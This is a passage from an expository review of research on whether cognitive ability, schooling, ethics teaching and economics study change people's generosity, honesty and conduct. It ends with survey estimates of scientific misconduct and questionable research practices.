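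Donations recorded in the tax register made up 47% of everything individuals and organisations gave to the approved charities. The rest included bequests, company donations, and gifts that were small or anonymous. A man who gave only through collecting tins would have counted as a non-donor, as would one who gave no money but spent his weekends repairing a neighbour's roof. Elinder and Erixson acknowledge that less able people may be equally helpful in other ways.

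Voting is even harder to interpret. One vote almost never decides an election, so a purely selfish person has little reason to vote, and some economists treat voting as a small service to others. But people also vote out of habit or to help their own side win. Fewer than half of Swedish voters voted in the 2009 European election, and someone who is confused by the European Parliament may stay home without being any less considerate.

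Some evidence suggests that green choices reflect concern for others, although people may also choose a car to save money on fuel or impress the neighbours. In *Social Preferences and Environmental Externalities*, Campos-Mercade, Ek and colleagues (2025) gave 3,718 people real choices in which they could gain money by imposing costs on others. Those who held back threw away less unsorted household waste, according to administrative records, and said they bought more eco-friendly products.

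Vaccination provides the clearest evidence that ability can affect whether people carry out a good deed more than whether they want to. Being vaccinated against COVID-19 protects other people as well as the person vaccinated. Elinder's final report on his research grant, *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, says that more able Swedes were vaccinated sooner and in greater numbers, even compared with their own twin brothers. But the gap almost vanished where people were sent a pre-booked appointment. If less able people had objected to vaccination or cared less about infecting others, an appointment letter should not have made so much difference. They may have found it harder to work out when and where to go. Much of the gap in giving could have a similar cause, since donors also have to get round to giving.

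*Learning to give* (2026), a study of American siblings, supports the same conclusion. It used the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, a long-running survey, to relate helpful behaviour to polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each very weakly linked to an outcome, in this case years of education or performance on cognitive tests. Genes are fixed at conception, so nothing people do later can affect their score. Parents who pass on these variants may also provide a more bookish home, which could itself affect how helpful their children become. Comparing siblings reduces this problem because they mostly share the same home.

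People with higher genetic scores for education were more likely to give blood, donate to charity and volunteer. The score explained about 2% of the variation in these activities, or a correlation of about 0.14. But it had no clear link with informal helping, such as doing a favour for a friend or neighbour. If the genes that lead people to stay in school also made them kinder in general, one would expect a link with both kinds of helping. Formal helping involves dealing with an organisation such as a blood bank or charity, whereas informal helping mostly requires noticing that someone needs help. The link with formal helping also shrank substantially once the researchers accounted for how much education people had completed.

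The main evidence on the other side is self-reported. In survey data used by Elinder and Erixson, 581 of the men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the military tests rated themselves 0.15 of a standard deviation higher. The researchers could not check whether the men who called themselves altruistic were the ones who gave, because their agreement with the respondents did not allow it. More able men may also know better which answer sounds good, or may count their donations as altruism while less able men don't count favours such as driving a neighbour to hospital.

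### Ability, trust and a hard childhood

*What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), a study of survey data from 24,140 people in Britain, found that those with higher cognitive ability were more likely to think that most people can be trusted. The link was weaker for people who had grown up in disadvantage, even after the researchers adjusted for their current circumstances. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence makes people more trusting, but early hardship cuts this benefit*, reports that it was about half as strong for this group. The University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life* adds that the link is strong in rich countries but much weaker in poorer ones.

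Trust is a belief about how other people will behave, and a kind person can be wary of strangers. The British results fit those of the laboratory trust games, in which reflective people were more willing to trust a stranger but not clearly more decent themselves. Trusting strangers works out well for someone who has mostly met reliable people, and an able person will learn this faster. Someone who grew up among people who let him down has learned to be wary, and may have good reason to be.

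The results also show that a correlation between ability and a social trait can depend on circumstances. The link between ability and trust differs in strength between rich and poor countries, and between people who had easy and hard childhoods. We would not expect this if ability led to trust by itself. A strong link in one population is therefore weak evidence for what would happen in another.

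### Ability and violent crime

*Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) matched the military test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975 with records of violent-crime convictions. It counted homicide, assault, robbery, kidnapping, arson, threats and similar offences between 1973 and 2009, but not sexual offences.

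Men with a violent conviction scored lower on average. Among men who grew up with a full brother, the gap was 0.72 of a standard deviation, or about 11 IQ points. Of these men, 6.6% had a violent conviction. The estimates imply a rate of about 5.5% for men of average ability and about 11% for men one standard deviation below average.

Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town hardly changed the link. But these are crude measures of family background. Two families with the same income can raise their sons very differently, so Frisell and colleagues also compared brothers with each other.

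Comparing brothers makes the link between test scores and crime look weaker even if family background plays no part in it, because luck accounts for a larger share of the differences in brothers' scores. Suppose that 10% of the variation in test scores is luck, such as a bad night's sleep before the test. Full brothers' scores correlate at about 0.49, so looking only at differences between brothers removes about half of the total variation. It removes none of the luck, because one brother's bad night doesn't affect the other's score, so luck makes up about 20% of the variation that remains. Frisell's team therefore calculated how far the link should fall from luck alone. The table gives their coefficients, where a number further from zero means a stronger link between low ability and violent convictions.

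| Men compared | Ignoring family | Between brothers, if only luck mattered | Between brothers, as found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-brothers raised apart | −0.18 | −0.16 to −0.17 | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers raised together | −0.18 | −0.16 to −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Full brothers raised together | −0.19 | −0.14 to −0.17 | −0.10 |

The ranges assume that luck accounts for 10% to 20% of the variation in scores. Luck can explain the whole fall for half-brothers who grew up apart, but not for brothers who grew up together, so something in their shared upbringing must contribute to both low ability and violence. Frisell and colleagues suggest parenting, including neglect and abuse. The full brothers' coefficient implies that a man one standard deviation below average would have about an 8% chance of a conviction instead of 11%.

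Most of the link remains after the comparison, which does not always happen with this method. For example, *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders* compared siblings among more than 650,000 Finns and found no evidence that lower family income in childhood leads to arrests for violent crime.

Frisell and colleagues warn against treating the association that remains between brothers as the effect of intelligence. Comparing brothers fully removes an influence only if brothers share it fully. Impulsivity runs in families about as much as intelligence does, so pairs in which the more impulsive brother is also the less intelligent one could produce this association even if impulsivity were the only cause.

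Convictions also depend on who gets caught. Suppose 10% of able men and 10% of less able men commit an assault, and courts convict 30% of the able offenders and 60% of the others. The conviction rates would then be 3% and 6%, even though the two groups were equally violent. Frisell and colleagues think something like this probably explains part of their result. Less able offenders may be easier to identify, more likely to tell the truth under questioning and worse at defending themselves in court. Earlier researchers had claimed that ability is linked about as strongly to the offences people admit in surveys as to recorded ones. If they were right, there is a limit to how much of the gap can be explained by differences in detection.

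Violence is also the kind of harm for which intelligence is least useful. A study of embezzlement or investment fraud might give different results, because those crimes require a position of trust or some financial skill. And a man may refrain from hitting people because he doesn't want to lose a good job, which makes him safer to be around but not necessarily kinder.

### Schooling reforms as natural experiments

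People who stay in school longer commit fewer crimes, give more and vote more, but they also differ from early leavers in ability, upbringing and patience. A natural experiment can separate the effect of schooling from these differences when something outside people's control changes how much schooling they get. If a country raises the school-leaving age, pupils born just before and just after the cutoff for the new rule should be alike in most other ways.

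In *The Effect of Education on Crime* (2004), Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti compared men who had grown up under different school-leaving ages, which American states had raised at different times. They found that longer schooling reduced arrests and imprisonment. They also used a survey in which young men reported their own offences, and concluded that schooling affected how much crime men committed, not just how often they were caught.

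Sweden provides an even better test because it introduced its reform place by place. Between 1949 and 1962, more than 1,000 municipalities replaced seven or eight years of compulsory school with nine and stopped sending more able pupils to separate schools. The new national curriculum was meant to produce better citizens. It put less weight on Christian ethics, patriotism and duty, and more on critical thinking and democracy. It also put more weight on solidarity beyond the family and the nation, an idea quite close to Peter Singer's expanding circle.

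Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist used this reform in *The Effect of Education on Criminal Convictions and Incarceration* (2015). They found that longer schooling made men less likely to be convicted or imprisoned, but found no clear effect on women.

School could reduce crime in several ways without making anyone kinder. A boy in a classroom has less time to get into trouble. The reform also raised later earnings by about 1.4%, and people with more to lose have more reason to avoid prison. To test whether school made people more considerate, researchers need to look at behaviour that brings the person no such benefit.

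Almén, Elinder and colleagues (2025), in *Does Education Foster Civic-Minded Citizens?*, studied 1.26 million Swedes born between 1943 and 1954, using turnout in seven elections and referendums, gifts to charity between 2012 and 2015, and records of who had given blood between the ages of 57 and 62. Swedish blood donors receive at most a small present, so giving blood is probably the best measure of kindness of the three.

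Almén's team compared changes between places. Suppose one town introduced the new school for children born in 1948 and its neighbour did so only for those born in 1952. The team could measure how much children born in 1948 differed from those born in 1947 in the first town, then subtract the same difference in the second. This removes the effects of any lasting difference between the towns and of anything that affected all Swedes born in 1948.

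Almén and colleagues first measured how the outcomes varied with years of schooling. For example, each extra year went with 3.5 percentage points more giving. The reform increased schooling by an average of only 0.28 years, because many pupils would have stayed on anyway. If schooling caused the difference in giving, the reform should have raised giving by about one percentage point. The table compares such predictions with the effects they found, in percentage points.

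| Outcome | Difference per extra year of school | Predicted effect of the reform | Actual effect (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of elections voted in | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 (−0.09 to 0.23) |
| Gave to charity | 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.54 (−0.98 to −0.09) |
| Gave blood at 57–62 | 0.2 | 0.06 | −0.12 (−0.26 to 0.02) |

All of the predictions fall outside the range consistent with the data. Pupils who went through the new schools were no more public-spirited in later life, and were very slightly less likely to give to charity. Their gifts to foreign aid also fell, even though the curriculum taught international solidarity.

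Almén and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that schooling has no effect on these behaviours, and people who stay in school longer were already different. The other is that longer schooling encouraged these behaviours, but the new curriculum discouraged them by dropping lessons about duty and Christian charity. Children of educated fathers provide a partial test, because most of them would have stayed in school anyway, so the reform changed their curriculum but added little schooling. Their giving fell by 0.9 points, as the second explanation predicts, but their voting and blood donation did not fall, which counts against that explanation.

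Almén's team then used surveys to examine reforms in 11 other European countries. They found no clear effect on voting or giving, though these estimates are much less precise. Blood donation appeared to rise by about seven points across all the reforms. It did not appear to rise in the countries where the reforms had clearly lengthened schooling, so extra schooling is unlikely to be the reason.

Longer schooling may have changed opinions more than conduct. Cavaille and Marshall (2019), whose method Almén and colleagues followed, found that people whom such reforms kept in school longer were less hostile to immigration later in life. But someone can come to believe that foreigners' interests count and still not send them any money, and the step from that belief to giving is the hardest to explain in Singer's account.

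These reforms added one or two years of schooling for teenagers who would otherwise have left. University or earlier teaching might have more effect. The results don't contradict the twin comparisons, because the two designs measure different things. Twins with the same upbringing can differ in how quickly they learn or how well they plan, and an extra year of lessons may do little to change those traits. But the reform results make it less likely that able Swedes give more because school taught them to.

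### A mentor for a year

Other research suggests that children can become more prosocial if they get more of an adult's time. In Germany, Fabian Kosse and colleagues randomly assigned primary-school children either to meet regularly with their own volunteer mentor for a year or to have no mentor (*The Formation of Prosociality*, 2020). They measured prosociality by combining the children's choices in games, answers to questions about trust, and mothers' reports of everyday behaviour.

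The mentored children became more prosocial, and the difference was still there two years later. Children from poorer families had started out less prosocial than better-off children, and the programme closed that gap. Kosse's team found that children were also more prosocial if their mothers were, and if their mothers spent more time doing things with them. They concluded that children learn to be prosocial from close contact with people who behave that way.

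Comparing this result with the Swedish reform is not quite a fair test of whether relationships, rather than lessons, make people kinder. The German children were younger, and Kosse and colleagues followed them for two years, while Almén's team measured what people did decades after they left school. An effect of mentoring could also fade by the time a child is 60. Mentors presumably teach children things too, so the trial did not entirely separate knowledge from affection. Still, the Swedish pupils received more instruction, some of it directly about caring for others, without becoming more generous. The German children had a mentor who spent time with them every week, which is itself an example of the behaviour Kosse's team measured.

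## Ethics professors, ethics classes and economics students

The Swedish school reform taught pupils about solidarity without making them more generous, but school lessons involve only a small amount of moral thinking. Ethics professors do much more of it, so studying them is a stronger test of whether learning about morality improves conduct.

### Stricter opinions, similar conduct

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have done most of the research on this question. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) describes their survey of professors at universities in five American states. They received answers from 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers in other fields and 167 professors outside philosophy, 58% of those they asked. The professors rated how good or bad various kinds of conduct were, and then reported their own conduct on eight issues.

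Where possible, the researchers checked the answers against voting registers and the membership list of the American Philosophical Association. They had also sent professors up to three emails each while posing as students. The table combines survey results with the email figures in Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), *The Behavior of Ethicists*, an overview of their studies.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
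|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammals' meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Said they ate none in a typical week | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Said a typical professor should give to charity | 91% | 76% | 75% |
| Said they gave at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Rated giving blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Had given blood recently, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
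| Rated ignoring students' emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Replied to the researchers' emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the groups did not differ significantly in whether they had eaten it the previous evening. More ethicists said they ate no meat at all, but people seem to have understated how much they ate in a typical week. Among those who claimed to eat meat at one meal a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, though one meal in seven days would make the figure 14% at most.

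Ethicists reported giving more to charity than other philosophers did, but about as much as professors outside philosophy. The researchers also promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity in return for completing the survey. This raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%, while 59% of ethicists responded either way. The result doesn't suggest that ethicists care more about charity, though $10 is too little to reveal much about anyone's generosity.

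Professors of all kinds overstated how reliably they answered students' emails. Of 122 who claimed to answer every student and had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. Some later explained that they had been thinking of students whose names they knew. Ethicists weren't noticeably more honest in the survey either. Among those missing from the association's membership list, 44% of ethicists and 39% of other philosophers claimed to be members.

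Schwitzgebel had earlier looked for missing books in leading American and British university libraries, using fairly obscure works that mostly specialists would borrow. Of the ethics books that were off the shelf, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence that ethicists steal, because nobody knows who took the books, and comparing two groups on 17 measures gives about a 40% chance of finding at least one difference this large by luck.

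Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 such measures to compare ethicists with other philosophers. Ethicists broke the norm in 20.8% of observations and other philosophers in 21.1%. The margin of error runs from 1.5 percentage points in the ethicists' favour to 0.8 points against them, so any average difference on these measures must be small. More than half of the observations came from conferences, where the researchers recorded behaviour such as talking during presentations, leaving cups behind and not paying the registration fee. When every measure was given equal weight, the rates were still close, at 30.1% for ethicists and 31.0% for other philosophers.

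Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on the large majority of issues. But their opinions weren't consistently stricter this time, and on some issues they were more lenient than other professors. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists held stricter views and reported eating less meat. A later survey in mainland China also found few differences between ethicists and other professors, though only 368 of the 4,482 professors contacted replied.

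### Why insight might not change conduct

One explanation is that moral reasoning mostly produces justifications for what people were going to do anyway. If so, thinking more about ethics should bring people's opinions closer to their habits without changing the habits. The voting results fit this well. Ethicists, other philosophers and other professors voted equally often, but ethicists' opinions about voting matched their voting records better (*r* = 0.36) than other philosophers' (0.14) or other professors' (0.01) did.

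The reverse was true of charity. The correlation between how much respondents thought a professor should give and how much they said they gave was 0.33 for ethicists and 0.62 for professors outside philosophy. Across all the issues, opinions and conduct were about equally consistent in the three groups. Many ethicists also held uncomfortable opinions, which people making excuses for themselves tend to avoid. Of those who condemned eating meat, 27% had eaten it at their last evening meal, so they had evidently not persuaded themselves that it was acceptable.

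Schwitzgebel has suggested that people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist may conclude that everyone should give away 10% of their income, notice that colleagues give 3%, and give 3% too. This would explain why people with stricter moral opinions so often behave no better than others. It would also mean that moral insight could improve behaviour if a whole community acquired it, because people would then compare themselves with a higher standard.

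The measures may also be too crude. Returning library books and answering emails are a small part of how someone treats other people, and Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they never observed, for example, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. Some comparisons also left little room for ethicists to do better than other professors, since about 96% of the professors whose records they could check had voted in the 2008 presidential election.

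The groups may also have differed from the start. If people with weak moral feelings are drawn to ethics because they have to work out by argument what others feel at once, reflection might have raised them to the average. Or people who already cared about animals or poverty may have gone into ethics for that reason, in which case their strict opinions are weak evidence about the effects of studying it. Surveys of professors can't settle this, because people choose whether to become ethicists.

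### A class on eating meat

Researchers can decide which students study a moral question. Schwitzgebel did so with Bradford Cokelet, another philosopher, and Peter Singer, whose arguments have persuaded many people to stop eating meat. Cokelet and Singer predicted a class on the ethics of meat would change what students ate. Schwitzgebel, with the ethics professors in mind, predicted it wouldn't.

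*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports on 1,143 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. About half read a short article arguing that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals, discussed it for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The rest had a similar class on giving to charity. The researchers then examined 13,642 campus food purchases by the 495 students who had paid with their student cards.

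Before the class, 52% of larger purchases ($4.99 or more) contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, 45% did among students who had discussed meat, and still 52% among the others. The drop came from many students eating somewhat less meat, and the researchers could identify only one who seemed to have become a vegetarian. The drop lasted at least several weeks, with no sign of fading.

A second measure showed no difference between the groups. Each student received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Students used only a third of the vouchers, and in each group 10% of those used went on a vegetarian meal. Whether this conflicts with the receipts depends on how the effect should carry over to a restaurant where nearly everyone ordered meat. If the class had cut the odds of buying meat by 22%, as it did in the receipts, it would have changed only two or three voucher meals in 100, too few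 to detect with 373 vouchers. If it had cut the number of meat meals by about 12%, also as in the receipts, it would have changed about 11 in 100, which would probably have been detectable.

The experiment was not properly randomised, because the researchers could fill paired classes almost at random in the spring but not in the autumn. The two groups had bought almost identical amounts of meat beforehand, though, which makes an important difference between them less likely. The instructors for the meat classes were also all vegetarians, so students may have been following a likeable example more than an argument.

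Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) addressed this in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* by using mostly non-vegetarian instructors and showing the video to only half of the classes. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, and meat purchases overall fell by a similar amount whether or not the instructor was vegetarian.

| Purchases of $4.99 or more containing meat | Before | After |
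|---|---|---|
| Class with video | 51% | 37% |
| Class without video | 50% | 47% |
| Students not taking the courses | 52% | 53% |

Among larger purchases, the fall in the classes without the video could easily be due to chance. Among purchases of any size, the fall was from 30% to 25%, which is only just significant (p = 0.047). The receipts came from only 113 of the students who took the class, and the comparison group was students who hadn't enrolled in these courses, so this study is weaker evidence than the first that the class caused the change. It does suggest that reading and discussion alone can change opinions, since the share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose by about as much without the video (37% to 56%) as with it (35% to 51%).

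### How far the result extends

Other classes and videos have had similar effects, although they mostly concerned the climate. Andrew Jalil and colleagues studied 215 economics students at Occidental College in California, some of whom heard a talk about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Accounts differ on how long the effect lasted. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat purchases fell from about 58% to 54%, then gradually returned to roughly their old level by the end of the academic year. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, the effect weakened after the first semester but was still significant over the full year. In a larger follow-up, Jalil's team found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points that lasted for three years.

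In the most recent replication, from Britain, Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025, *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*) showed people a film about either farming and the environment or renewable energy, then gave them a café voucher. Of those who saw the farming film, 73% used the voucher for a meal without meat, compared with 29% of the others. These figures come from just 39 people, all of whom had signed up to watch something about sustainability. In a second study, with 102 students, about 20% of those who saw a film about the environment or the ethics of eating animals chose a plant-based dinner, and nobody in the comparison group did.

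Not every attempt to reduce meat consumption has worked. In three randomised experiments reported in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat and animal products* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021), a 20-minute film greatly changed what people intended to eat but not what they ate.

Students in California may also have been unusually ready to change their minds about meat, and teaching on other topics may not have the same effect. Students in the charity class read an article in which Singer argues that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries when it could save a life. Afterwards they were *less* inclined than the meat group to say they would avoid expensive luxuries. They may have resented the lesson, or realised how much they would have to give up. The researchers did not measure whether the students gave any money away.

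Even when an ethics class changes students' behaviour, it is hard to tell whether moral knowledge is the cause. The article on meat contains both facts about how farms treat animals and a moral argument based on them. A student who already disliked cruelty might have needed only the facts. Similarly, some players in the experiments on wilful ignorance became more generous once they knew how their choice would affect a stranger. Opinions about whether eating meat is wrong also predicted purchases poorly (*r* = −0.13 in the first study), so changes in moral belief may explain only part of the effect.

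The results for students and professors conflict less than they seem to. Ethicists were 8 percentage points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat the evening before. The margin of error runs from 18 points less likely to 2 points more likely, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the classroom. Ethicists may also have made any changes they were going to make when they were students, or students may change more readily because a class discussion alters their idea of what other students do.

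The follow-up study shows some sign of this kind of peer influence. At the end of each class, students could pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. The share who pledged ranged across classes from 5% to 79%, far more variation than chance would produce. One instructor recalled a student standing up and announcing that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

### Moral reasoning scores and behaviour

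Psychologists have also studied moral reasoning in people who have never taken an ethics class. Most of this work follows Lawrence Kohlberg, who asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife. He scored their reasons, whichever answer they chose. Fear of punishment scored low, respect for law and social order scored higher, and principles that anyone could accept scored highest.

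People who score higher on moral reasoning tend to behave somewhat better. In a 1980 review, Augusto Blasi counted 57 studies out of 75 that had found some link of this kind. His count does not measure how strong the link is, but later meta-analyses of young offenders and reoffending estimate it.

Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) pooled 50 studies and found that young offenders scored 0.76 of a standard deviation lower on moral reasoning than other people their age. They report that the gap remained after they allowed for intelligence. This control matters because answering Kohlberg's questions well takes some verbal skill, and the gap in cognitive ability between Swedish men with and without a violent conviction is similar in size. The gap in moral reasoning was larger for offenders in custody, which could mean that worse offenders reason less maturely or that life in an institution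 holds back their reasoning.

Studies that measure reasoning first and conduct later partly address this problem. Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011) pooled 19 studies of almost 16,000 offenders and found a correlation of only 0.11 between more mature moral development and not reoffending. For moral reasoning specifically, the correlation was about 0.20, similar to the correlation between honesty-humility and behaviour in laboratory games.

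In all three groups, the professors' opinions were only weakly related to what they did. Across the issues in the survey, the correlation between judging something right and doing it was between 0.16 and 0.24. Professors who said it was wrong to ignore students' emails replied to 63% of the test messages, and the other professors replied to 61%.

A link found among offenders may not extend to ethicists. Learning to see a theft from the victim's side could make a teenager less likely to steal, but a finer theory of property may not have that effect on a professor who already sees the victim's side. Test scores are therefore a poor substitute for observing behaviour, though researchers usually settle for them. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that a meta-analysis of ethics courses for scientists did not try to include behaviour, because almost all the studies had measured reasoning, attitudes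 or knowledge of the rules.

### Does economics make people selfish?

Economics students take something like the opposite of an ethics class. Introductory courses often assume that people pursue their own interests, and teach that defecting is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once. If lessons shape character, these might make students less cooperative.

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had Cornell University students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%. In other subjects, students closer to graduation defected less often, but among economics students the rate hardly differed. The study compared younger and older students at one time, so it doesn't show how any individual changed.

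The same researchers also questioned students at the beginning and end of a term. They asked, for example, whether the students would return a lost envelope containing $100, and whether they would expect a stranger to return one. Answers became more cynical in an introductory economics class whose teacher specialised in game theory than in an astronomy class. The change was smaller in a second economics class, whose teacher specialised in economic development. This is some evidence that the content of the teaching matters, but the students had chosen their own classes and were only predicting what they would do.

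Anthony Yezer, Robert Goldfarb and Paul Poppen (1996) left stamped, addressed envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students returned 56% of those left in economics classes and 31% of those left in other classes. The 64 envelopes are too few to prove that economics students are more honest, but the result suggests a problem with the games, since a student who has just studied the prisoner's dilemma may treat it as an exam question and give the textbook answer.

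Selection is easier to separate from training in records that follow the same students' real donations over time. At the University of Zurich, students decide anonymously each term whether to add a few francs to their fees for funds that help other students. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier (2003) found that economics students gave less because of the kind of people who chose the subject, and that studying it did not reduce their giving.

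Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose (2011) linked donations by University of Washington students to the courses each student had taken. Economics majors were less generous than other students, but they didn't become less generous as they took more economics. Students in other majors did give less after taking an economics course, possibly because the ideas were new to them, while economics majors had already absorbed them or held them to begin with.

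Daniele Girardi and colleagues tested a similar possibility with games in *Does Studying Economics Make You Selfish?* (2024). They compared changes in students over a term of intermediate microeconomics with changes in students who weren't taking it. The four courses they studied differed in content, but none had a detectable effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they believed others to be. Students at that level have usually taken an introductory course already, so these results don't rule out that the first course has an effect like the one Bauman and Rose found.

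## Research misconduct and integrity training among scientists

Economics students mostly seem to differ from other students before their first lecture. Scientists are selected and trained for longer, in both cases to find out what is true, so their conduct can help show whether a career in research makes people honest. Research misconduct is the most telling evidence because it defeats the purpose of research. Fabrication means inventing data, and falsification means altering data or results to change what they show. A chemist who makes up a measurement still doesn't know what the real one would have been, and she misleads everyone who relies on her paper.

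Someone who wanted only to understand the world would rarely have a reason to fabricate data. An invented result could occasionally help her by winning a grant that pays for the next real experiment, or by persuading doubters of a theory she is sure is right. But if many scientists fabricate data, then either other motives, such as keeping a job, often outweigh curiosity and training, or many scientists weren't especially curious to begin with.

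Misconduct is a more limited test of kindness because its victims are mostly people the scientist never meets, such as readers, rival applicants and, in medicine, future patients. A scientist can also report all the data faithfully and still bully students, and research on integrity seldom covers such behaviour. *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate* (Nazarovets, 2026) reviewed 229 survey and interview studies from 2016 to 2025. Accounts of life in research groups often describe senior researchers exploiting junior ones or pressing them over authorship, but the questionnaires rarely measure these separately.

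### How many scientists admit to misconduct

The best-known estimate of research misconduct comes from *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009), a meta-analysis of surveys. In seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct, an average of 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once. In 12 surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12% knew of someone who had.

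*The 'shades of grey' in research integrity* (Entradas, Feng and Sousa, 2026) reports that a later meta-analysis of studies from 2011 to 2020 found that close to 3% of scientists admitted misconduct. That figure includes plagiarism, which Fanelli left out, so it doesn't show that fabrication has become more common.

The Dutch national survey produced a much higher figure. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, report answers from 6,813 researchers in all fields. They estimate that in the previous three years 4.3% had fabricated data, 4.2% had falsified some part of their research, and 8.3% had done at least one of these.

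This is about four times Fanelli's figure, although it covers only three years of each person's career. Dutch researchers need not be less honest than others, because the survey used a method called randomised response, which makes it safer to confess. In the simplest version, everyone tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads mark "yes" whatever they have done, and those who get tails answer truthfully. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession. But if *p* is the share of people who have fabricated data, the share marking "yes" will be

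1/2 + *p*/2.

If 54% mark "yes", *p* must be about 8%.

This protection makes the estimate less precise, because half of the answers contain no information. It also means that a small share of people not following the instructions can shift the estimate by as much as the differences researchers are trying to measure. The estimate falls by five percentage points if one in 20 of the people who get heads mark "no" because they are innocent, and it rises by nearly five if one in 20 of the innocent people who get tails misread the instructions and mark "yes".

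The Dutch results show signs of this kind of noise. Someone willing to invent data would presumably also be willing to alter them, so many of the people who had done one should have done the other. But the survey found that 8.3% had done at least one, exactly the share expected if fabrication and falsification were unrelated (1 − 0.957 × 0.958). Among arts and humanities scholars, the estimates were 0.7% for fabrication, 6.1% for falsification and 8.4% for at least one of them. The true share for at least one can't exceed the sum of the other two, so the discrepancy must come from imprecision. The official margin of error for the overall figure, 6.2% to 10.3%, is therefore probably too narrow.

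### Why the estimates differ

The wording of a question also affects how many scientists admit to misconduct. When Fanelli counted only questions that used the words "fabrication" or "falsification", the admission rate fell from 1.97% to 1.06%. Scientists were more willing to say that they had modified results to improve the outcome than that they had reported something they knew was untrue. Some of those who admitted modifying results had presumably removed genuine errors from their data, and others may have falsified data without realizing it or admitting it to themselves.

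More scientists also seem willing to manipulate data than admit to having done so. Fanelli describes a survey of biomedical trainees at the University of California, San Diego, in which 4.9% said they had modified results, while 81% said they would select, omit or invent data to get funding or a publication. The 81% greatly overstates how many would commit fraud, because it includes trainees who would only leave data out, which can be legitimate. At the University of California, San Francisco, 3.4% of postdoctoral researchers said they had modified data, and 17% said they would select or omit data to improve their results.

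The figures for colleagues are higher partly because several people may know about the same case. If two people in a department of 100 have falsified data and seven different colleagues know about each of them, 2% of the department has committed misconduct and 14% knows of a case, much as in Fanelli's averages. One American survey reduced this double counting by questioning only one researcher per department, and 5.2% of respondents had observed fabrication or falsification in the previous three years. The figures for colleagues may also be higher because people judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves.

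Audits can detect misconduct that scientists don't confess. Fanelli reports that the US Food and Drug Administration routinely audited clinical studies between 1977 and 1990 and judged 2% of the investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Editors of *The Journal of Cell Biology* found improperly manipulated images in eight of 800 submitted papers. But auditors and editors miss some cases, especially when the fraud is skilful.

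Most researchers don't answer these surveys. The Dutch response rate was about 21% at the institutions where the team could calculate it. People who have falsified data may avoid a questionnaire about integrity, which would make the true rate higher. People angry about misconduct, however, may be especially keen to answer questions about colleagues. Overall, the evidence suggests that at least one scientist in 50 has at some point fabricated or falsified something, and the true share could be several times higher.

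### Lesser breaches

Questionable research practices are far more common than fabrication, but estimates of how common depend on which practices researchers count. Two large surveys asked about a wide range of practices in several countries. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Austria, Britain, Croatia and the United States. In *Why researchers cut corners*, Brooker (2026) analysed answers from 3,050 researchers, mostly in Europe. The table compares these surveys with the Dutch survey and one by Entradas and colleagues of 1,573 researchers in Portugal.

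| Survey | Practices each person was asked about | Who counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooker | 8 to 12 | Did at least one "often" or "always" in the last three years | 29% |
| Gopalakrishna and colleagues | 11 | Gave at least one a score of 5 or more, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), for the last three years | 51% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 9 | Used at least one in recent publications | About 90% |
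| Entradas and colleagues | 12 | Had done at least one at all | 91% |

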